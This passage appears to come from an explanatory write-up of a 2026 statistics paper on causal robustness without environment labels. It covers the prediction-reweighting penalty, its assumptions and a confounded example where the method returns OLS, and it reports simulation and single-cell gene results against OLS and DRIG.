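*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that needs no environment labels. It assumes that the noise in Y is independent of the causal function's prediction. The causal function's expected squared error is then the same at every predicted value, so it stays the same if we reweight the records according to their predictions. Each reweighting acts as a synthetic environment.

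For a candidate function, the penalty takes three steps:

1. For every threshold, select the records with predictions up to that threshold.
2. Subtract the overall average squared error from the average in the selected records, and multiply the difference by the share of records selected.
3. Square the results and average them over the thresholds.

The method minimises the ordinary risk plus λ times this penalty. For any finite λ, this is equivalent to protecting against reweightings by predicted value, with larger reweightings penalised more heavily. These reweightings leave the distribution of Y given X unchanged, so the guarantee does not cover shifts under hidden confounding that change this distribution.

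As λ grows, the method selects the function with the lowest risk among those whose error does not vary with their predictions. This is the causal function only if all of these functions are uncorrelated with the noise in Y, which cannot be tested in general.

The running example violates these assumptions. In a single group with X ← H + noise and Y ← X + 2H + noise, where H and the noise terms are normal with variance 1, the causal coefficient gives an expected squared error of x² + 3 among people with schooling x, which varies with x. The OLS coefficient of 2 gives an expected squared error of 3 at every x. The method therefore returns OLS, as it does whenever X and Y are jointly normal and the class includes the least-squares predictor. The method allows a hidden confounder that affects both Y and predictors that do not cause Y, but not one that makes the noise depend on the causal prediction.

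The method can still separate causes from consequences of Y. In a simulation with one cause, one consequence and non-normal noise, OLS had an error of 2.86 on data like the training data, but between 8.93 and 13.86 when the way the consequence was generated changed. Yang and colleagues obtained errors of about 4 in every case, about the same as the causal function's. A neural network version was less successful. Under the strongest change, the penalty with λ = 5,000 reduced its error from 5.01 to 2.30, but the causal function's error was about 1.

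On the earlier task of predicting one gene from nine others in single human cells, they measured the largest error over 50 interventions on other genes. They chose the tuning parameters by test error, so the figures are the best each method could do. When trained only on cells without interventions, the new method had a largest error of 0.741, compared with 1.113 for OLS. With one labelled intervention in the training data, a version that applies the penalty within each environment reached 0.731, compared with 0.993 for DRIG. With seven labelled interventions, DRIG did better than this version, at 0.662 against 0.729, and combining the two methods gave 0.645.
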